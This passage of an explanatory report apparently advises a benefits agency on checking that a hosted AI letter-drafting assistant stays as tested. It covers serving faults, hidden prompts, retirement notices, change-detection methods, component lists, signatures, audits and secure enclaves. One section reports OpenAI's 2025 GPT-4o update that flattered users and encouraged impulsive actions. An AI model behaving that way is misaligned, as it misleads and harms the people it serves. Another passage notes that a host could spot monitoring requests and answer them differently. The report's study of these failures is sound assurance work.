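The other two faults affected only Anthropic's own service. A wrong setting on its TPU servers occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers. A change to the code that selects tokens also exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug could make the software discard the most likely next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and turning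 on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

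The agency's own test would probably have missed the first fault too. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about four of 500 test letters would have gone to the wrong servers, and at Bedrock's peak rate, about one. Misrouted users also tended to stay on the wrong servers for follow-up requests, so one caseworker could have received several bad drafts in an afternoon while a colleague saw nothing unusual. The agency can improve its chances of catching such a fault by spreading test letters over several days and accounts, and by asking caseworkers to report odd drafts and when they appeared.

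### Prompts and filters added on the way

Even when an endpoint serves the model faithfully and without faults, the vendor's instructions may change what the caseworker sees. Neumann and colleagues' tests showed that hidden prompts can change how a model treats people. They also describe an order of priority in which the vendor's instructions override the integrator's, which override the user's. If the integrator's prompt requires a full explanation of appeal rights and the vendor's discourages legal advice, the model may follow the vendor's, and the integrator could see the result without seeing the prompt that caused it.

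Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that open weights do not solve this problem, because the software around an open model can remain hidden. An agency could have an expert examine every weight and still not know that its host adds a safety prompt or filters the output.

The rank-based test can help a little here. Zhu and colleagues secretly added prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and the test detected them in 86% to 90% of trials, averaged in the same way as before. They did not try milder prompts, such as a request to be brief. The test also cannot show what a hidden prompt contains, so the agency would have to ask the host.

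### What a claim has to name

"The model gives the right appeal deadline" is too broad for the agency's safety case. The evidence could support a narrower claim, such as "From 2 to 6 March, the assistant gave the right deadline in 492 of 500 English letters about housing and disability benefits, using this model version at this host's endpoint, with the attached settings, prompts and filters." The dates matter because an endpoint can change after the test.

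How much the agency can fill in depends on who runs the model. Pape and colleagues recommend different details for three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What to name | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agency or integrator runs the model | Exact model file, precision, engine and version, hardware, generation settings, prompt format | Little, if someone records it |
| A host runs it | Host, exact model name, test date, all settings sent, any version code the host returns | Engine, batching, hidden prompts, later updates |
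| A router picks a host for each request | All the host's details, plus the router's rules, the host chosen each time, and any retries or switches | Often the same as for a host, and sometimes which host answered |

The agency should record each unknown in the safety case as an assumption. A cloud security audit may not resolve these unknowns, because a host can pass even if the audit doesn't record the model's precision or repetition penalty.

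Routers need the most care because they may have sent the 500 test letters to several hosts and may send the next letter to one that nobody tested. He et al. avoided this by fixing each request to a single host and turning off automatic switching. If the integrator did the same, an outage at the host would stop the assistant, and caseworkers would have to write letters themselves until the host recovered. The agency may prefer that to sending letters from an untested endpoint, but it should decide before the first outage.

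## Recording and detecting changes to a model

The agency's test from 2 to 6 March describes the assistant as it ran that week. To rely on the result in April, the agency has to know whether anyone has since changed the model, the instructions around it or the computers that run it. How much it hears depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Example in the benefits office | What the agency is likely to hear |
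|---|---|---|
| Announced replacement | The vendor retires the model and recommends a successor | A date some weeks or months away, if the integrator forwards the notice |
| Update under the same name | The host sends requests for the old model to a newer one | A few days' warning, or a line in a changelog |
| Altered prompt or filter | The vendor tightens a filter against legal advice | Usually nothing |
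| Altered serving software | The host installs a faster inference engine or new hardware | Usually nothing |

How much notice an agency gets of a change is a poor guide to how much harm the change will do. A new filter that deletes the sentence about appeals could hurt more claimants than a replacement model that the agency had two months to test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. The explanation was rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Checking Grok's version number would not have revealed these changes, because they were in the prompt.

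### What a change record contains

A configuration record is a dated list of everything that shapes the assistant's behaviour: model version, inference engine, prompts, filters, tools and data. A change record explains the difference between one such list and the next. After a model update, the agency's might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | The model version at the host; prompts, filter and engine stayed the same |
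| When | 14 April at 09:00, for all requests |
| Why | The vendor is retiring the old version |
| Which tests someone reran | The same 500 closed cases, on 16 April, with the same settings |
| What got worse | Wrong deadlines rose from 8 letters to 13; nobody tested letters in Polish |

The agency needs the exact time of a change so that it can find the letters drafted afterwards. If the host moves customers over gradually, the record should give the start and end of the rollout. The reason for a change helps the agency decide what to recheck. If the host compressed the model to save money, the agency has reason to recheck amounts. If the vendor trained the model to resist misuse, it may now refuse ordinary requests more often.

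As with a change of host, the totals do not show which letters went wrong. The new version might have corrected six of the eight old errors and introduced 11 new ones, so the record should list the individual cases.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a US federal procurement clause that requires much the same information. The contractor's notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. But the contractor must give notice only of material changes that degrade performance or truthfulness, or weaken safeguards, so a firm that believes its update is an improvement may never do so.

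### Retirement notices

Model replacements are best documented when the provider announces them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company notified developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models. Requests to a retired model fail, so an integrator cannot unknowingly keep using a substitute.

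The agency would have fewer than 61 days, because Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own service, and the agency isn't one of them. If the integrator takes two weeks to forward the notice and three more to adapt its prompts and filter, the agency has 26 days to test the result and decide. Zava points out that a buyer can know exactly when a model will be retired and still not know whether its replacement works.

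OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, and warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice, half the stated minimum, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference in its list of retirements. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

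Some hosts redirect requests instead of letting them fail. Together AI, which hosts open models, can redirect requests for a model to an "upgraded" version after three days' notice, according to the policy in its *Deprecations*. The upgrade may include further fine-tuning and safety tuning, but the new version must belong to the same lineage and behave much like the old one. Together AI currently redirects requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, which has about twice as many weights. An integrator that changed neither its code nor the model name in its settings could therefore be running a model the agency had never tested. Customers who need the old version can rent a dedicated endpoint.

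Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) announced a similar switch, from Kimi K2.5 to the more expensive K2.6. The agency also cannot treat a host's published list as a complete record. For example, Together AI still lists a redirect from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3.1, although it removed V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026.

Intermediaries may also drop a model long before its vendor does. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September, four weeks before Anthropic gave notice. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gave 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on the company's service, although Anthropic expects to keep both until at least the summer of 2027. The earliest removal date anywhere in its chain is the one that matters to the agency.

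Microsoft's cloud for US government bodies, Azure Government, leaves part of the decision to the customer. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose between three settings:

- The deployment moves to each new default version, with at least two weeks' notice.
- It stays on the current version and moves to a successor when that version retires.
- It never moves automatically, and stops working on the retirement date.

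Microsoft sends warnings at least 60 and 30 days before it retires a model, but the replacement may reach the government cloud only about 30 days before the retirement date. Customers can try it earlier in the commercial cloud if their rules on personal data allow. When Microsoft retired an early version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 wherever a matching one existed.

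For a benefits office, the third setting protects the safety case best, because no untested model can start drafting letters. However, it causes an outage if somebody misses the date. An agency that chooses this setting needs a named person to read the warnings, and it should probably ask the integrator which setting applies today.

### What a version pin promises

A version pin is a vendor's promise that a named endpoint will keep serving the same model version. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The commitment does not cover the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that selects tokens. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and it considers such an update the most likely cause if a pinned model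 starts to behave unexpectedly.

A pin therefore protects the agency against an update under the same name and delays a replacement until the retirement date, but it does not protect against a tightened filter or a new inference engine. In 2025 Anthropic still described snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms" and said they "do not change". The newer wording better fits the events of August and September 2025, when faults on the company's own servers degraded some of Claude's answers without any change of version.

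Microsoft goes further for Azure Government, stating that security patches to the software running a model do not affect the model's outputs. This statement covers only patches, so the agency would still want to be told about a change of engine, which altered one model's maths score by 16.6 points in Pape and colleagues' tests.

It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. On Anthropic's service, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, identifies one fixed version. Google also offers aliases for its Gemini models that move automatically to each new stable version. An integrator who records only "Sonnet 4.5" leaves it unclear whether the version was fixed, so the configuration record needs the full identifier and a note on whether the version it refers to can change.

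### A harmful update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update passed the company's checks.

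The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. A change record that listed each change with its own good test result would not have revealed the problem.

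OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the positive figures. It later called this the wrong decision.

Users had little chance of noticing the change from the documentation. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT on Wednesday 23 April, Saturday 26 April and early on Monday 28 April tested three different configurations.

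A comparable update might make the benefit-letter assistant too encouraging about a hopeless appeal. The agency's test of amounts and deadlines would miss this because, as with OpenAI's tests, nobody had thought to measure it. Caseworkers might notice if someone asked them whether recent drafts felt different and took a vague answer seriously. OpenAI has promised to treat such behavioural problems as grounds to block a launch, to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations.

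OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT. An assistant that called a dated version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API would have been better protected. The two routes also differ in their retirement notices. OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' warning before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and at that point left it available to developers.

### Tracking log probabilities

Where nobody announces a change, a customer can look for one by sending the same request again and again. Running a full test every hour would be expensive, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for the smallest request that would do. Some services return, along with each token, the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a 60% chance becomes −0.51 and a 35% chance becomes −1.05. They fluctuate slightly between identical requests, mainly because the host processes each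 request alongside different traffic, which means that a customer cannot simply check whether two sets of numbers are equal. Log-probability tracking compares averages instead:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates (between five and 20 of them, depending on the service).
2. Repeat this several times, for example ten, to get a reference sample. Do the same later for a new sample.
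3. Average each candidate token's log probability within each sample. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Calculate S, the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
5. Pool all the replies, shuffle them into two random groups of the original size and recalculate S. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

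For n candidate tokens, the calculation in step 4 is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

where a and b are a token's averages in the old and new samples. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 last week and average −0.56, −1.08 and −2.43 today. The differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.03, so S is 0.07. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the numbers normally fluctuate. If only four of 1,000 shuffles produce an S of 0.07 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation.

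Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They had fine-tuned the models, deleted some of their weights or added random noise, in steps from barely perceptible to drastic. They compared the method with two others:

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
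| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | The text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The costs assume one sample per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. It is uncertain whether the method is more accurate than the algebra test, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864–0.958 against 0.802–0.944), but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper, which makes hourly checks practical. It could also detect much smaller changes of some kinds. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed about 6% to be deleted and MET needed half. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that alters the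 weights very little.

The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An ordinary 5% threshold would have raised about 438 false alarms a year at each endpoint, so they instead compared each day's 24 replies with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S rose above 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 is large, corresponding to the candidates' probabilities typically rising or falling by a factor of about 2.7.

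They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, run by seven of the providers. The rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year, and the true rate could well be higher because the threshold was strict. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37, even though their published weights might lead customers to expect stability. OpenAI and xAI, serving their own models, had one suspected change in 9.7 years of combined observation, compared with 36 in about 33 years for the other eight providers. An agency that picks an open model because nobody can alter the published file still has to monitor the host for changes to the model it serves.

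Nobody outside the providers knows what changed. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method needs log probabilities, which most services don't return. Of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also restrict access without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocks one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own service.

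### Detecting changes from text alone

Two newer methods need only the words a service returns. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses prompts for which the model has two equally likely first tokens. Such ties are more common than one might expect because computers round the numbers inside a model.

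B3IT sets the temperature to the minimum, so that the output varies as little as possible. For two tokens A and B with internal scores a and b, at temperature T:

probability of A ÷ probability of B = e^((a − b) ÷ T)

If the scores are exactly equal, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If a small change to the model then raises A's score by 0.01, the exponent at a temperature of 0.001 is 10, and A becomes about 22,000 times as likely as B. A prompt that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces A. The choice of prompts matters so much because the same change would have had no visible effect if A's score had already been much higher than B's.

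To find suitable prompts, B3IT sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It samples five of them 50 times as a reference. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. Even if the model had not changed, a prompt evenly split between two first tokens would produce the same token in all three replies in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts would do so in only about one check in 1,000.

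B3IT detected alterations to nine small models with an AUC of about 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 a year. MET, the best of the other text-only methods, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched, far more than the share that returns log probabilities.

They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, the redirect from Mistral 7B to the 14B model. This confirms that the method can find a real replacement, but the other seven changes are unconfirmed. The four-day minimum would have missed the faulty GPT-4o update, which was fully live from a Friday to a Monday.

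B3IT may not work as designed on the newest Claude models because Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its API, so customers can no longer choose the minimum temperature. Chauvin and colleagues found that higher temperatures produce more candidate prompts, but of lower quality.

Stability Monitor takes a broader sample. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, usually every few hours. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compares the new answers with the baseline using a measure called energy distance. For each prompt:

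energy distance = 2 × average distance between old and new answers − average distance among the old − average distance among the new

For each prompt, the distance between the old and new answers is close to zero if both come from the same distribution, however varied the answers are. The system adds up the distances for all prompts, runs a permutation test and accumulates the evidence over successive checks. After it declares a change, the newest answers become the baseline.

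In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues swapped the model family, the version, the inference engine or the numerical precision, and the system detected each change at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. Most of the researchers work for Project VAIL, which runs the system, and they report few details about how often it raises false alarms.

Leshin and colleagues found that the stability of one model can vary greatly between live services. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, detected none. Leshin and colleagues warn that a host can look permanently unstable if it spreads requests over varied hardware, so DeepInfra probably did not replace the model several times a day. In December, their system flagged a change at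 another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

### After an alarm

Only Parasail's answer made that alarm a usable change record, because the statistics alone would have looked much the same if the host had compressed the model or an attacker had tampered with it. Some alarms are almost certainly harmless. At a host called Chutes, Chauvin and colleagues saw the output tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. The size of the signal doesn't measure danger either, since a better model could produce a large S and fine-tuning that removed a safeguard could produce a barely detectable one.

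The absence of an alarm is just as hard to interpret. A monitor that sends "x" to the host's endpoint bypasses the integrator's prompt and filter, so the integrator could rewrite both without triggering an alarm. A host's filter that deletes the sentence about appeals would not change the first token, and neither would a setting that shortens answers at busy times, an example Chauvin and colleagues give. A one-letter prompt would not reveal a fault that affects only long case files. A dishonest host could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the original model.

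The agency can cover some of these gaps by sending a few closed cases through the assembled assistant every day and checking the finished letters. If it uses 20 cases that the assistant has always got right, and a change spoils 5% of letters at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad letter is about 64% on the first day and 95% by the third. A change that spoils one letter in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed for weeks, so the agency would still depend on the host or vendor to report it.

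## Component lists, signatures, audit reports and proofs

The agency cannot inspect its host or vendor, so it has to rely on the records they send. The relevant records are component lists, digital signatures, security audit reports and proofs that a particular test was run on a particular model, though these proofs are so far used mainly in research. Even with valid records of all four kinds, the agency might still not know whether its letters give the right deadline.

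### Component lists

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a "nested inventory" of the elements that make up software. The firm that builds the software usually writes the list, and its customers consult it. For example, Plexal and GCSCC recount that in December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public code library, where it passed for part of the AI toolkit PyTorch and stole data from users. A firm with a current component list could search it for that name. The benefits agency could likewise search its list for a model's name if another customer found that the model confused two kinds of deadline.

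These lists began as inventories of code, but the two main formats now have fields for AI. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, gained them in version 3.0 (2024), and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, in version 1.5 (2023):

| What the agency wants to know | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor trained the model | A description of the training, plus separate entries for datasets | Links to datasets, with their owners and any sensitive data |
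| How well it did in tests | Metrics | Metrics, the part of the data they cover and a confidence interval |
| What it does badly | Limitations | Technical limitations and performance trade-offs |
| How risky it is | A rating of low, medium, high or serious | Ethical risks and what the vendor did about them |

A CycloneDX list could therefore record that the assistant gave the right deadline in 98.4% of English letters about housing and disability benefits, with an interval of 96.9% to 99.2%. But a supplier can leave almost all the AI fields empty, and anything it does enter is its own unverified statement.

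Governments have started to set out what a component list should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems, to be used in addition to the general ones for software. They cover models, datasets, software components, providers and licences (CSO Online, *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also replaced a 2021 version of the general elements with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), and the French agency ANSSI expects it to change as AI does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Australia's cybersecurity agency advises organisations that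 buy AI or ordinary software to require component lists for both and keep them up to date (ASD's ACSC, 2025).

The best evidence on how complete such lists are comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They took 97,940 models that people had downloaded more than 100 times from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX list for each from its public documentation. The tool also scores completeness out of 100. Each category of fields has a maximum number of points, and a list earns them in proportion to the fields it fills. On average:

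20 (required fields) + 8 (metadata) + 16.4 (identity and licence) + 5.9 (model card) + 6.8 (links) ≈ 57

Penalties for missing important fields brought the mean down to 54.3, and the best lists reached only 68.7. Even these scores overstate the lists' quality, because nearly every list got the same 28 points for required fields and metadata. The lists earned about a fifth of the 30 points available for the model card, which holds most of the information about behaviour.

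Individual fields were patchier than the total suggests:

| Field | Share of lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero for intended use is hard to believe, since many model cards on Hugging Face have a section on it. The tool probably failed to extract the text, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may affect which fields appear. Publishers' habits clearly matter too, since 49% of lists included limitations when publishers cited a paper and named their datasets, compared with 7% when they did neither. Researchers generated all these lists from open repositories, so they don't show what a commercial vendor would send a customer who asked.

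A component list shows what its author says is in the product. It doesn't show whether the host is running that product, and it can cover only the components its author knows about. If the integrator knows the model only by its commercial name, its list will contain that name and none of the model's own components. The list also describes only one release. When the model changes on 14 April, a list from March still looks complete, but its entry for the model, which the agency cares about most, is wrong.

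### Signatures and build records

A digital signature can tie a weights file to the firm that made it. The vendor first runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short code. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code is 64 characters long. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The rest takes four steps:

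1. The vendor lists the hash of every file in the model.
2. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the vendor holds.
3. The host downloads the model, hashes the files and compares the results with the list.
4. The host checks the signature with the vendor's public key, which anyone can have.

If both checks succeed, the host has the files the vendor signed, unless somebody has stolen the key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way. An agency that uses open weights can also use the hash to link a test to a deployment. An expert who examined the file can record its hash, and the host can later show that it loaded a file with the same hash.

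A host that compresses the model breaks this connection, because the compressed file has a new hash. Even if the host acted honestly, someone has to sign a statement that the new file came from the old one, and the agency has to decide whether the old test results still apply.

Signatures also don't show what happened to a file before its maker signed it. ASD's ACSC warns that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose software many governments used, attackers inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong.

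Build records are meant to cover that earlier stage. The system that assembles the software signs a statement listing the source files, the build instructions and the output files. For a model, the equivalent would name the training data, the code and any earlier model the vendor started from. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a research tool that produces a signed component list during training, with hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment. A customer could in principle confirm a build record for ordinary software by repeating the build. Repeating a large model's training would cost far too much, and rounding differences could still produce slightly different weights, so the agency would have to trust the system that signed the record.

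A signature on a weights file doesn't go out of date the way a component list does, since the file stays the same. But if the vendor finds a fault and withdraws a version, the old signature will still pass verification. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a register of the versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved, and someone would have to remove the withdrawn version from it.

The user of a closed endpoint can't run any of these checks because they never have the file. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the user receives only the model's reply. The host could send the agency a genuine signature for the approved version while running another. The agency also couldn't confirm the precision, the hidden prompt or how much reasoning the model did before it answered, all of which *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists. The most the agency can ask for is a dated statement from the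 host that its servers check the signature each time they load the model. Those checks would catch a corrupted download or a mix-up between versions, but the statement wouldn't protect the agency from a host that lies.

### SOC 2 reports

Hosts often answer customers' questions about assurance with a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes the report under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, giving its opinion on the host's controls, such as who can log in to the servers and who approves changes to them. The audit always covers security, and the host chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months, so the agency should ask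 for this type.

The integrator may have a SOC 2 report, but the auditor will often have used the "carve-out" method, which leaves subcontractors out. The report then lists the controls that the integrator expects its host to have, but the auditor doesn't test them at the host. Like a module in a safety case, the report supports a conditional claim that the integrator's controls work if the host's do. To complete the argument, the agency also needs the host's report and must check that the controls in it match the ones the integrator expected. If the host's report carves out the model vendor, the agency needs a third report.

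Some of the assumptions are about the agency itself. Auditors call these complementary user entity controls, meaning things the customer must do for the supplier's own controls to be enough. A typical one is removing the accounts of people who leave. If the agency forgets, a former caseworker could read claimants' letters for months even though the integrator's report is still valid. An AI integrator might also require that a person check every output. An agency that cuts checking to one minute per draft during a backlog may have broken a condition of the report it relies on.

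A Type 2 report is out of date by the time anyone reads it, because the auditor can't finish until the audit period ends. Suppose the integrator's report covers the year to 31 December, and in late April the agency asks for something newer. The integrator can supply a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, stating that it knows of no material change to its controls since the report. Its managers sign the letter, and no auditor tests its claims. Many customers accept such a letter for a gap of about three months.

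The model change on 14 April falls inside this gap, and the letter could be truthful without mentioning it because it covers the controls rather than the product. If the integrator's staff approved the new model through the usual procedure, the control on changes worked as the report describes.

### FedRAMP

US federal agencies generally have to use cloud services that have been through FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud security. An assessor checks the service against controls from a NIST catalogue, 323 of them for a service of moderate sensitivity. Each agency then decides whether to authorise the service for its own use, and can reuse the existing assessment to make that decision.

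If the integrator builds its assistant on an authorised host, it inherits some of the host's controls, so it doesn't have to prove again that the data centre has guards and locked doors. It shares responsibility for other controls. For example, the host might provide encryption that the integrator has to switch on. The host publishes a table that divides the work, and some of it always falls to the agency, such as deciding which caseworkers get accounts. Inheritance saves a lot of repeated effort, and it works because a locked door protects every customer's data in the same way. A model's accuracy can't be inherited like this because it depends on what each customer asks the model to do.

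Since 2025 FedRAMP has been moving from advance approval of significant changes to a system of notices. How much warning an agency gets depends on the type of change:

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary security patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an AI service that already has approval, if no new service receives federal data | Within ten business days after the change |
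| Transformative | A new AI feature that handles federal data in a different way | 30 business days before, with further notices nearer the time and afterwards |

The adaptive example makes sense for security, because a second model on the same servers adds little risk to federal data. A replacement model could plausibly fall into the same class for the same reason. At 1,000 letters a day, the agency might then send 14,000 letters before the notice arrived. FedRAMP's newer assessment route, 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks that providers can run far more often than once a year. Those checks also cover security, so running them more often wouldn't help with this problem.

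Suppose the host replaces the agency's model with one that always gives claimants 14 days to appeal instead of 30. Staff log in properly, the data stay encrypted and a manager approves the change, so every control works and both the FedRAMP authorisation and the SOC 2 report remain valid. A SOC 2 audit can optionally cover processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes information completely and accurately. But the auditor measures the host against its own commitments, so the audit would not catch the wrong deadline if the host had promised only to run a model.

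The audits do support some of the agency's claims. One of the harms in its safety case is a letter that reveals another person's details. A good audit is evidence that outsiders can't read the stored case files, but not that the assistant never copies an address from one claimant's file into another's letter.

### A test inside secure hardware

Readers of a conventional test report have to trust whoever ran the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses secure hardware to reduce that need for trust. It relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, here a signed statement containing a hash of the program loaded in the enclave. Anyone who knows the approved program's hash can check whether the two match.

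For a test on benefit letters, the protocol would work like this:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, the vendor sends it in encrypted form to an enclave that compresses it. The enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the compressed copy to the hash of the original.
2. **Audit.** The vendor and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The vendor then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test cases and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single score in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test cases and the scoring program.
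3. **Use.** Another enclave loads the model for everyday work and refuses to continue if its hash differs from the published one. Every reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test score.

The vendor never sees the test cases, so it can't train on them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The last step also lets users of a closed endpoint check that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which they otherwise couldn't do. The drawback of this secrecy is that only the total score is revealed. An agency that wanted to know which of its 500 letters had the wrong deadline would need the vendor to agree to a scoring program that reveals more.

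Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The largest model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
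| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the second comparison, but that figure compares ordinary processors without an enclave to a graphics processor.) This is affordable for an occasional test. If the assistant writes 400 tokens per letter, 500 letters (200,000 tokens) would take about 30 hours and cost around $12, not counting the time to read the case files. Running the agency's everyday letters this way would be much harder, because caseworkers would wait more than three minutes for each draft.

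Most of the slowdown comes from running without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics processors with built-in secure hardware could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. However, they note that the technology did not yet support models spread over several processors, which includes the largest models.

The parties using an enclave must still trust the company that made the secure hardware, which in this prototype was Amazon. An agency whose host is Amazon would rely on the same company for both the service and the proof. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. That makes a false score less likely, but a flaw in any one of the products could expose the model or the test. Researchers have found such flaws before, and an attestation from hardware with a known flaw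 loses much of its value, even if the test was run honestly.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

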